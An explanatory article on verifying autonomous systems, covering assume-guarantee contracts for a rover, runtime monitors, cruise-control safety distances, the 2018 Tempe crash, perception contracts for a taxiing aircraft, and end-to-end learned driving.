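A₁(i₁) → ◇G₂(o₂)

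The first two lines are the contracts. The third connects the first node's output to the second node's input, and the fourth requires the first node's guarantee to be strong enough to satisfy the second node's assumption. If the first node's assumption holds, the first node eventually produces an output that the second can use, and the second eventually meets its own guarantee.

Take Localisation and Navigation. Localisation guarantees exactly one estimated position and Navigation assumes exactly that, so the fourth line holds at once. Localisation assumes nothing, so Navigation eventually meets its guarantee without any further condition. (Navigation also receives commands from the agent, but its contract assumes nothing about them.)

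Neither contract requires the estimate to be correct. A Localisation node that always output the rover's starting point would meet its contract, and the two contracts would still fit together.

Further rules cover a node that sends output to several others and a node that receives input from several. The researchers use the rule for several inputs to connect Navigation and the radiation sensor to the agent. They conclude that if the rover has one estimated position and the reading is not negative, the agent eventually meets its guarantee. This conclusion no longer includes the sensor's thresholds, so an engineer has to add the sensor's guarantee again to show that a reading of 300 sends the rover to the exit.

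Contracts let engineers replace one node without redoing the rest of the argument. The researchers wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, to the same contract, and proved it with Dafny's verifier.

The rules also have a drawback, because what they derive from the contracts may not be what the engineer wanted. In the earlier project, the researchers first stated the requirements for the whole rover and then checked that the component contracts implied them. They proved that the rover never runs out of battery, but with the newer rules they could derive only that the same rover recharges fully when required.

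The researchers also reviewed 56 earlier papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would suit the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 were about swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of members, which the rules can't yet handle.

### Mismatched meanings

The agent's contract contains a serious mistake that the joining rules did not reveal. In English, its third guarantee is that the rover returns to the exit if it inspects a waypoint and finds dangerous radiation, or if there are no more waypoints. In simplified notation, the printed formula is:

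∀i ((label is red or orange) ∨ (there is no waypoint i + 1)) → command = move to exit

The formula doesn't connect `i` to the rover's current position, so it has to hold for every `i`, including 12. Because there is no waypoint 13, the agent would always have to order a return to the exit. Another guarantee requires it to order an inspection whenever it is at a new waypoint. It can issue only one command at a time, so no agent that ever reaches a new waypoint can meet this contract.

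The real agent probably behaves sensibly, because AJPF did not check this formula. The researchers translated the contract by hand into properties that AJPF accepts, such as "if the agent believes the radiation is red, it eventually believes it is going to the exit". These properties are reasonable but not equivalent to the contract. The researchers acknowledge that their approach has no formal link between a contract and the verification of a node. They also apply the joining rules by hand, and hope to automate this with a theorem prover. A prover could also check that each contract can be met.

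Another mismatch is over what counts as high radiation. One requirement for the whole rover is to inspect every waypoint as long as the radiation is not high, defined as red. But under the agent's contract and program, the rover also turns back at orange. A single orange reading at waypoint 4 would end the mission with eight waypoints unvisited, even though no reading had been red.

The researchers caught a third mismatch themselves. One AJPF property required the agent to eventually carry out an inspection after reaching a waypoint. But the `inspect` action doesn't name a waypoint, so the agent could skip the inspection at waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. They added a version of the property based on the agent's own record of its inspections.

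Test results are hard to fit into contracts of this kind, because "for all" doesn't allow exceptions. In the 47 runs, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 cm in each direction and concluded that Navigation met its contract. But the worst run ended 43 cm away, which is outside that tolerance whatever the direction. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, but the worst run and the best, at 8 cm, are enough to make it at least 3.7 cm, so the figure was probably meant to be 4 cm.

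*ScenicProver* (2025) instead gives each contract a probability of being satisfied, which suits tested components better, including learned ones.

### What runtime monitors cover

The researchers also built a tool, VANDA, that turns contracts into runtime monitors. Each monitor reads the messages between nodes and publishes a warning if a node breaks its guarantee. Over 30 runs, the monitors slowed the rover negligibly.

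VANDA monitors only guarantees. The researchers reason that a node's assumption normally follows from another node's guarantee, so checking both would duplicate work. That reasoning doesn't apply to assumptions about the outside world, such as the assumption that radiation readings are not negative. If such an assumption fails, the monitors may report a broken guarantee but can't identify the cause. The Curiosity monitors were more useful here because they checked the Dafny model's assumptions about wind and radiation.

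Monitors can also check only the messages they receive, so the researchers had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs for monitors to check. If Localisation reports the wrong position, the monitors may all fail to detect the error.

Tests on real hardware can expose such problems. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 requirements checked partly in Dafny and partly by monitors. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical arm revealed gaps in some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

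### How far apart must two cars be?

The cruise control agent comes with an earlier proof by other researchers about the car's motion. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars under a certain kind of control never collide. KeYmaera works on *hybrid programs*, which combine ordinary program steps with differential equations for motion.

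The basic model has a leader and a follower in one lane. The leader can accelerate or brake freely within physical limits. The follower can always brake, and if it has stopped, it may stay still. It can choose any acceleration up to a maximum, A, only if a condition called Safe holds. It may take up to ε (epsilon) seconds to react to a change.

The condition comes from the worst case. Suppose the follower has just started to accelerate when the leader brakes as hard as any car can, at B. At that moment, the follower's speed is v_f and the leader's is v_l. The follower doesn't react for ε seconds and then brakes at b, the weakest full braking that the model allows.

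1. While it fails to react, the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε.
2. It then needs (v_f + Aε)²/2b to stop, which equals v_f²/2b + (A/b)(εv_f + Aε²/2).
3. Its total distance is therefore v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(εv_f + Aε²/2).
4. The leader stops after v_l²/2B.

The follower must stop behind the leader, so Safe requires:

gap > v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/2B

This is the condition that Loos and colleagues published, rearranged to give the gap. KeYmaera's proof shows that if the follower starts far enough behind the leader, it always remains far enough behind to stop in time. The proof therefore also rules out a collision before the cars stop, which comparing their stopping places alone would not.

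Dennis and colleagues reproduce the condition in their paper on the agent but leave out the term εv_f, the distance the car covers at its existing speed before it reacts. The omission makes a large difference at motorway speeds. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the follower brakes at 5 m/s², the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the reaction time is half a second.

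| | Original condition | As printed in the agent paper |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance from 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 90.0 m |
| Extra distance because of the reaction time | 21.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| **Gap needed** | **55.1 m** | **34.1 m** |

With a gap of 35 metres, the printed condition allows the follower to accelerate. If the leader brakes hard at that moment, it stops 91 metres ahead of the follower's starting point. The follower needs 111 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary leader at about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h.

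The missing term is probably a misprint, because the theorem would be false with the printed condition and KeYmaera could not have proved it. Dennis and colleagues tested their agent in a small Java simulation that calculated Safe, possibly using the full formula.

The proof that the agent accelerates only if it believes `safe` would be the same however `safe` was calculated, because AJPF treated `safe` as a report that might or might not arrive. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume someone else has calculated `safe` correctly. They wanted to show that the agent's additional aims, such as reaching the speed limit, do not make it disobey the safety rule.

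Loos and colleagues extended their proof from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, and then to a motorway with any number of lanes. Manoeuvres that are safe separately may not be safe together. If two cars change lane at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third car may need to slow down and speed up at once. Their model therefore lets a car enter a lane only if it will be safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the one behind.

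Only the two-car proof contains the details of motion and control. An engineer who changes the cruise control has to redo that proof, and the proof for the whole motorway then follows as before.

### Does the agent meet the car's assumptions?

KeYmaera's theorem requires more of the agent than AJPF proved. When Safe does not hold, the follower in the hybrid program has to brake unless it has already stopped. An agent that held its speed instead would satisfy AJPF's property, because it would not be accelerating, but it could run into a slower car.

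The agent has a plan to brake when it loses the belief `safe`, but the plan applies only if the driver isn't already braking. A driver who touches the pedal lightly could therefore brake less than the theorem requires. To join the two proofs, engineers would need another property about the agent's braking and an assumption about the driver's braking.

They would also need to account for time. AJPF can show that the agent *eventually* brakes, but KeYmaera's theorem requires it to react within ε seconds, which is half a second here. That time has to cover the sensors, any radio messages, the abstraction layer and the agent's reasoning, including the `wait` step in its plan for reaching the speed limit. If this took a full second, the cars in the example would need a gap of 77 metres. The platoon theorem avoided this problem by assuming that the agent's reasoning takes no time.

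Allowing for a longer delay involves a trade-off. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, studied how long a car should wait for a radio update. A longer timeout makes the update more likely to arrive in time but lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

Contracts can include some of this information. In *Component-based CPS Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues use contracts that limit how much or how fast a value can change between one component and another. In one example, a leading car sends its position and speed to a follower. A limit on how fast the leader's speed can change lets the follower allow for an old message.

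The inspection rover's contracts have no such limits. The rule for a node with several suppliers assumes that outputs persist, so that all the inputs are available together. But if an old output persists too long, the agent could combine its arrival at waypoint 5 with a green label from waypoint 4. The researchers leave it to users to ensure the persistence assumption holds, and plan to add timing constraints.

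*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a form of contract that pairs an assumption about actions with a guarantee about states, which would suit the cruise control. The assumption would be that the car accelerates only when Safe holds and otherwise brakes, and the guarantee would be that it stays a safe distance behind the leader. AJPF would check the assumption, and KeYmaera would check the guarantee.

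### Circular assumptions

The rover's agent sends commands to the radiation sensor, and the sensor sends reports back. Suppose the sensor's contract guaranteed only that it would eventually send a reading if the agent requested one, and the agent's guaranteed only that it would eventually request the next reading if it received one. Both nodes could meet these contracts by waiting forever. An engineer who used each guarantee to justify the other's assumption would wrongly conclude that readings arrive. The two parts of Remote Agent that stopped on Deep Space 1 were waiting for each other in a similar way.

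The joining rules therefore exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. The researchers add a rule for loops in the flow of messages, but it assumes that every node finishes and produces a correct result for each input.

Circular reasoning can be sound for safety properties. If each component behaves well at every step as long as the others have behaved well up to the previous step, no component can be the first to fail. This argument doesn't work for properties that require something to happen eventually, because a component that never acts doesn't fail at any particular step.

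### Assumptions that nobody has checked

Some assumptions remain after engineers have joined all the contracts, because they concern the physical world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express their role in a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) → (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is a model of the machine, x is any data used in designing it, w is the real machine, and e is its surroundings. These four are written together as u, and A is an assumption about u. Ĝ is the guarantee proved about the model, and G is the corresponding claim about the real machine. A proof establishes only the first bracket, and nothing follows about the real machine without the second.

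For the cruise control, m is the hybrid program and Ĝ is the theorem that the cars never collide. The assumptions include a straight lane, accurate updates within ε seconds, brakes at least as strong as b and acceleration that changes instantly when the controller sets it. Loos and colleagues listed sensor inaccuracy and curved lanes as future work. If worn tyres reduced the follower's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the gap needed in the example would rise from 55 to 79 metres, and a controller that still used the old value would accelerate when it should brake.

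Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and checks on running systems. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions precisely enough to test. Assumptions about sensing and perception are often underspecified, and researchers seldom state those about neural networks at all. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test the limits of sensing, and state explicitly which starting conditions a guarantee depends on. The cruise control's theorem, for example, is explicitly limited to cars that start a safe distance apart.

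*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) proposes a framework of contracts for designing the layers of a control system together, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) is about computing them in a restricted form of temporal logic. Computing contracts automatically could prevent mistakes like the one in the rover's contract, but someone still has to measure how well a car's brakes work.

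## What is the proof worth when a neural network supplies the beliefs?

It is harder to measure how reliably a car recognises pedestrians than to measure its brakes on a test track. Many autonomous vehicles use a neural network to recognise pedestrians. A neural network is a program whose many numerical settings come from training on examples, such as labelled photographs. Using a trained model to turn sensor data into descriptions of the world is called *learned perception*. The abstraction layer passes those descriptions to the agent as beliefs.

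Suppose AJPF has proved that a car's agent crosses a junction only if it believes the way is clear:

□ (D cross → B clear)

As with the cruise control's belief `safe`, the proof holds wherever the belief comes from, even the toss of a coin. But a passenger cares about a different formula, in which `clear` is a fact about the road:

□ (D cross → clear)

To get from the first to the second, engineers need □ (B clear → clear), which means that the agent never falsely believes the way is clear. This is almost certainly untrue when a neural network supplies the belief, because practical networks make mistakes. At best, engineers can get a probability that the belief is false when the car crosses.

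### Three frames in a row

Suppose that when the way is blocked, the network wrongly reports "clear" in 1 camera frame in 1,000, so a programmer makes the agent wait for three "clear" reports in a row. AJPF can prove that the agent always waits, but the benefit depends on how correlated the errors are.

If a network gets 1 frame in 1,000 wrong and its errors in different frames are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.001³, or 1 in a billion. If each error instead persists to the next frame with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 in 10,000, which is 810,000 times higher. A test on separate photographs can't distinguish the two cases, because the error rate for a single frame is the same in both.

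Errors are likely to persist because successive frames show almost the same scene. A pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is just as hard to see a tenth of a second later. With persistence of 0.9, the agent would need 133 frames in a row to bring the chance down to 1 in a billion. At ten frames per second, that takes more than 13 seconds.

The longer the car waits, the more chances the network also has to be wrong. Ten seconds at a blocked road contain 98 overlapping sets of three frames. The chance that the network is wrong in all three frames of at least one set is about 1 in 10 million if errors are independent, but nearly 1% if they are persistent.

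### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline, shortened here.

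| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
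| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

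For about four seconds, every prediction put her outside the car's path. During that time, the software would have satisfied a rule that the car must avoid any object predicted to cross its path, and a proof that it followed the rule would have remained valid. Waiting for three consistent reports would not have helped, because the reports consistently placed her outside the path.

The car could still have stopped in time if its software had correctly predicted the woman's path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classed her as a bicycle. By the NTSB figures, the car was then about 48 metres away from her. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, stopping from about 45 miles per hour takes roughly 42 metres.

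By 1.2 seconds before impact the prediction was correct, so the outcome depended on the decision logic. The car could now avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than the software allowed. Its designers had specified "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the software did not brake while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software gave the operator no warning when the pause began. After the pause, if permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. It did not call for maximum braking to soften the impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

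Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, stopping from 43 miles per hour takes about 21 metres, roughly the distance left when the pause began. Full braking at that moment would at least have made the impact much slower.

A model checker could easily have shown that the software did not always brake when it predicted a collision, but the designers already knew this. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Unreliable perception had therefore led to a more dangerous decision rule. Fisher, Dennis and Webster separate the correctness of choices from the accuracy of beliefs, but engineers who design the choices have to know how accurate the beliefs will be.

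The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is reassuring about one known failure, but it doesn't show how often the new version makes other mistakes.

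### Calculating how often an aircraft leaves the taxiway

Boeing developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera sends pictures to a network called TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the risk that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

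An exact model would have to include the camera, the weather, the light and all 24 layers of the network. The researchers replaced all of this with a table of error rates. They divided the aircraft's possible positions into five bands and its headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Network reports left | Network reports straight | Network reports right |
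|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers combined this table, and a similar one for position, with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. At each step, the combined model draws a reading at random from the row for the aircraft's true state, the controller responds to that reading, and the aircraft moves. The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates the chance that the aircraft eventually fails.

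Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead. The published figures give a 27% chance that a misreading makes the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. There is then a 3.7% chance that another misreading makes it turn right again, beyond the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of failing in this way within two steps. This is much lower than the 30% error rate for heading because the next reading usually makes the controller correct the first mistake.

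But in this model, errors in successive images are independent. If a misreading of the heading persisted to the next image with probability 0.9, the chance of failure within two steps would be about 8%.

The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The paper then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

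| Lighting | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Light and dark mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is the result engineers would get from a single table of error rates for all the images. It is ten times too high for an aircraft in good light and far too low for one in the dark. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities too seriously because their models are highly simplified, so the contrast between the rows is more convincing than any single figure.

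Dividing the images by lighting also represents some of the persistence in the errors, since darkness usually lasts for more than one frame. If nobody knows the order in which conditions will occur, engineers can use a bound. Suppose the chance of failure in any one period is at most ε, as long as the aircraft starts that period in a suitable condition, and that an aircraft which survives is again in a suitable condition. Then the chance of failure over *k* periods is at most

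1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright periods alone, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01, so the chance of failure over five periods is at most 5%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they used ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 84%. That is too high to be reassuring, but the difference between the two bounds shows that darkness is the condition to work on.

### What does the network have to get right?

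Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement to a *perception contract*, a requirement on the perception component that is enough to keep the whole machine safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one automatically for TaxiNet.

They first checked that the modelled aircraft was safe with perfect readings, which rules out mistakes in the controller. Then they let the network report anything, and a program found every sequence of reports that could lead to failure. The contract forbids only those sequences, so it is the weakest requirement that guarantees safety in the model.

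The contract can be much simpler than the system. With three bands of position and three of heading, the controller and aircraft together had 99 states, while the contract had 7 and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. In the most detailed version, where the network had 303 possible outputs, the contract had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

Engineers can extract ordinary requirements from such a contract. For example, when the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heading right, the network is allowed two wrong answers. It may report that the aircraft is near the line and heading right, or that it is to the right of the line and heading straight. Both errors are harmless because they make the controller turn left, as the correct report would.

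The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the real network meets the contract, because the proof would need a model of everything the camera might see. They suggest using the contract as a runtime monitor, which aborts the journey as soon as the network makes a forbidden report. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft was safe with this monitor. It also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

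The monitor can recognise a dangerous report without a second sensor because the modelled aircraft starts in a known position and responds exactly to every steering command, so the monitor can calculate where the aircraft must be. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. A real aircraft slips and drifts, so the monitor's record would gradually become wrong, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also assumes that aborting is safe, which is reasonable for an aircraft on a taxiway, where it can stop, but not for one in flight.

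Watson and colleagues point out that contracts cannot measure how safe a system is when a component breaks its contract. Any real network will probably break its contract sometimes, so engineers still need to know its error rates.

### Catching doubtful answers

Another option is to detect images that the network is likely to misread. In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in TaxiNet's last layers that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, a guard rejects it and the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, the aircraft aborts.

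The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. The PRISM analysis predicted that aborts would be very rare, but its model assumes that each new picture has an independent chance of passing. Under that assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If a rejection persisted to the next picture with probability 0.9, the chance of ten in a row would be about 7%.

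This kind of guard detects failures similar to those in its data. If none of the images showed snow, a snow-covered taxiway might produce a pattern that matches no rule, and the guard would accept the reading. Detecting unfamiliar images requires comparing them with the training data as a whole, which these rules don't do.

A machine can also act more cautiously when its network's answer is doubtful. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method for designing a controller that accounts for a network's measured errors. In one example, a robot travels between waypoints while another object moves nearby. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed. The robot must complete its journey without a collision at least 90%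 of the time, and should be as safe and quick as possible.

DeepDECS uses two checks on each prediction. The first requires the network's confidence, after an adjustment to make it more realistic, to be at least 80%. The second requires the prediction to stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the input. Here is how often the network was wrong when it predicted no collision course, with the first check alone:

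| Confidence check | Predictions of no collision course | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 25,275 | 180 (0.7%) |
| Failed | 8,924 | 353 (4.0%) |

The controller can therefore proceed more readily after a prediction that passes. With one check, it needs four probabilities of waiting, one for each of the two predictions when the check passes and one for each when it fails. DeepDECS tries each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 combinations. PRISM calculates the chance of a collision and the journey time for each combination. DeepDECS discards controllers that miss the 90% requirement, and then any controller for which another is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

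Using both checks gave the results closest to those with perfect perception. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right, and these usually performed differently than predicted.

The error percentages in the table depend on how often the robot is on a collision course. This was true of 11% of the test cases, but the researchers' model of the robot uses 25%. At 25%, the share of wrong predictions among those that pass the check rises from 0.7% to 1.8% for the same network. DeepDECS allows for this by recording errors separately for each true situation, but someone has to supply the correct frequency of collision courses. It is also unclear which data the error rates describe, because the paper gives the test set as 49,000 cases in one place and as a fifth of 20,000 in another.

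*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to networks that change after deployment. When engineers update the network, the extended method produces a new controller from the updated network's error rates. This should help when conditions change, as long as somebody notices the change and collects suitable data.

A network can also indicate uncertainty by returning several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* uses test data to make the set of answers just large enough to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99% of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a shield, a component that restricts an agent's actions. If the set for a junction contains both "clear" and "blocked", a cautious agent should not adopt the belief `clear`. The chosen rate holds only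 if the images in use resemble the test data.

### Connecting error rates to a rational agent

The controllers for the aircraft and the robot are short lists of rules without goals or plans. Engineers using a Gwendolen agent would have to connect the network's error rates to a much larger program. Dennis and colleagues combine AJPF's results with assumptions that are plain logical statements, whereas "the belief `clear` is false in 0.7% of cases" is a statement about probability.

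Existing tools could probably calculate how often the agent crosses when the way is blocked. AJPF can export a model of an agent's behaviour to PRISM, and researchers have already used tables of error rates in PRISM for TaxiNet. An engineer would have to add the true state of the road to the exported model, because AJPF's random world contains only reports. The calculation in PRISM could also show whether a rule like "wait for three frames" is worth having, but only if the model represents how long errors persist.

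The original proof would still be useful with a neural network supplying the beliefs. If the agent crosses only when it believes the way is clear, every crossing into danger must involve a false belief that the way is clear. Engineers can then focus on measuring that kind of error. A network that often mistakes an empty road for a blocked one would be annoying, but it would not make the agent break the safety requirement.

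### What the error rates leave out

An error that never appears in the test data can still happen. In 629 of TaxiNet's test images the aircraft was far to the right of the line, and the network never reported that it was on the left. The model therefore gives this mistake a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 0.4%, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no such mistake in 629 independent images.

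Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this kind of uncertainty, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also had to leave out transitions that never appeared in the data, though including them in one small case hardly changed the result.

Very low error rates are hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a network is wrong in fewer than 1 frame in a billion, engineers would need about 3 billion independent frames without an error. Successive frames from one drive are not independent, so they would have to record far more than 3 billion. A confidence interval also accounts only for random variation among similar images. If all of the images come from dry weather, it gives no information about errors in rain.

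For most other components, engineers can rely less on tests by proving that the component meets a specification. The satellite's abstraction layer, for example, has an exact rule for when a thruster is broken, so people can check whether the code applies it. Nobody has such a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that networks typically learn from labelled data without any formal requirements.

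A perception contract does not supply the missing rule for deciding which images show a given situation. The TaxiNet requirements begin with facts such as "the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line" and specify only which reports are acceptable when those facts hold. Engineers can at least measure an aircraft's true position and attach it to each image, but with pedestrians, a person usually has to decide what the image shows.

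Robustness checks avoid this difficulty by testing only whether small changes to an image would change the network's answer. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly changed version therefore passes the check.

The software in Tempe had separate classes for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and it never settled on one for a woman walking beside a bicycle. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. More test images would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to include a person like her.

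## Does end-to-end learned driving defeat the argument?

The car in Tempe had one piece of software to predict where an object would go and another to decide when to brake. An *end-to-end policy* combines these jobs in one trained model that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, without a hand-written decision layer. If such a model drives well, a car may not need a small symbolic program to make its choices.

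The car industry now mostly uses learned decision-making, although several companies keep a separate safety component around it. This counts heavily against Fisher and Dennis's design as a way to build a car for city streets. Their reason for wanting readable decisions has held up better, as a long series of incidents involving robotaxis and school buses shows.

### From camera to trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a driving model of this kind. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, it takes two seconds of video from each of four cameras, text commands, and the car's recent positions and rotation. It produces written reasoning and a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be and which way it should face over the next 6.4 seconds. Other software steers and brakes to follow the trajectory, which the model soon replaces with a new one based on fresh video.

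The network uses only arithmetic to get from input to output. It turns the images into long lists of numbers, combines them across cameras and moments, and converts the result into a path. In the simplest form of training, engineers give the network recordings of real driving, compare its path with the driver's, and adjust all of the network's settings slightly to reduce the difference. The method is called end-to-end because the correction passes backwards through every layer, from the path to the pixels.

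AJPF has nothing to examine in such a network, because the network has no list of beliefs, goals or plans. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, and none is labelled as a belief such as `safe`. The network may well represent that a gap is too short, but probably as a pattern spread over many numbers.

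An engineer also can't list the percepts that matter by reading the network, because every pixel is an input. The engineer could easily write a Gwendolen agent with a single plan that requests a trajectory from the network and follows it. AJPF would verify this agent in seconds, but the engineer would learn nothing from the result about how the car drives.

Some researchers are trying to recover readable concepts from networks. Motional, a self-driving company, has worked with MIT on a "Concept-Wrapper Network" meant to make a driving network easier to interpret. Teslarati reports that Tesla has also built tools to make its network interpretable and testable. A recovered concept resembles a belief, but a proof about the network's choices would also need evidence that the path it chooses depends on that concept.

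### What the companies have built

"End-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and a system with separate modules can be trained in the same way. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov makes this point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For verification, it matters more what engineers can inspect and what can stop a bad decision. There are three main designs:

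- a single network, where engineers can inspect the input and the resulting path but little in between
- several learned modules that also produce readable outputs, such as a list of nearby objects
- a learned planner followed by an independent component that can reject its trajectories

Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service discussed below, combines the last two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned modules. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to locate objects quickly. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. The modules exchange learned lists of numbers that people can't read, but they also produce readable descriptions of objects and road layouts.

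A separate "validation layer" then checks each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and says it checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws. The post also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. The layer is not a rational agent in Fisher's sense, and the post mentions no formal proof about it.

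Waymo calls its early collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti", but it also rejects relying on a single network, warning that nobody can easily tell how one reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start.

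Tesla and Wayve, a London company, have gone further towards a single network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that an explicit, modular system was much easier to debug but that human values proved hard to write down as code. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees with a description of his system as a gigantic neural network between sensors and motion. But he says Wayve can't simply add data and hope that the network's hallucinations disappear, so the architecture has to be safe by design. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but found no details of how it works.

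NVIDIA supplies models and computers to carmakers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion in Expanding Automotive AI* describes NVIDIA's product as an end-to-end driving system with a "classical" safety system running in parallel. Mobileye, another supplier, divides driving into sensing, planning and acting. It explains in *Compound AI* (2025) that it hand-codes basic safety principles in its RSS model because they don't need to be learned.

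| Company | What chooses the path | What accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
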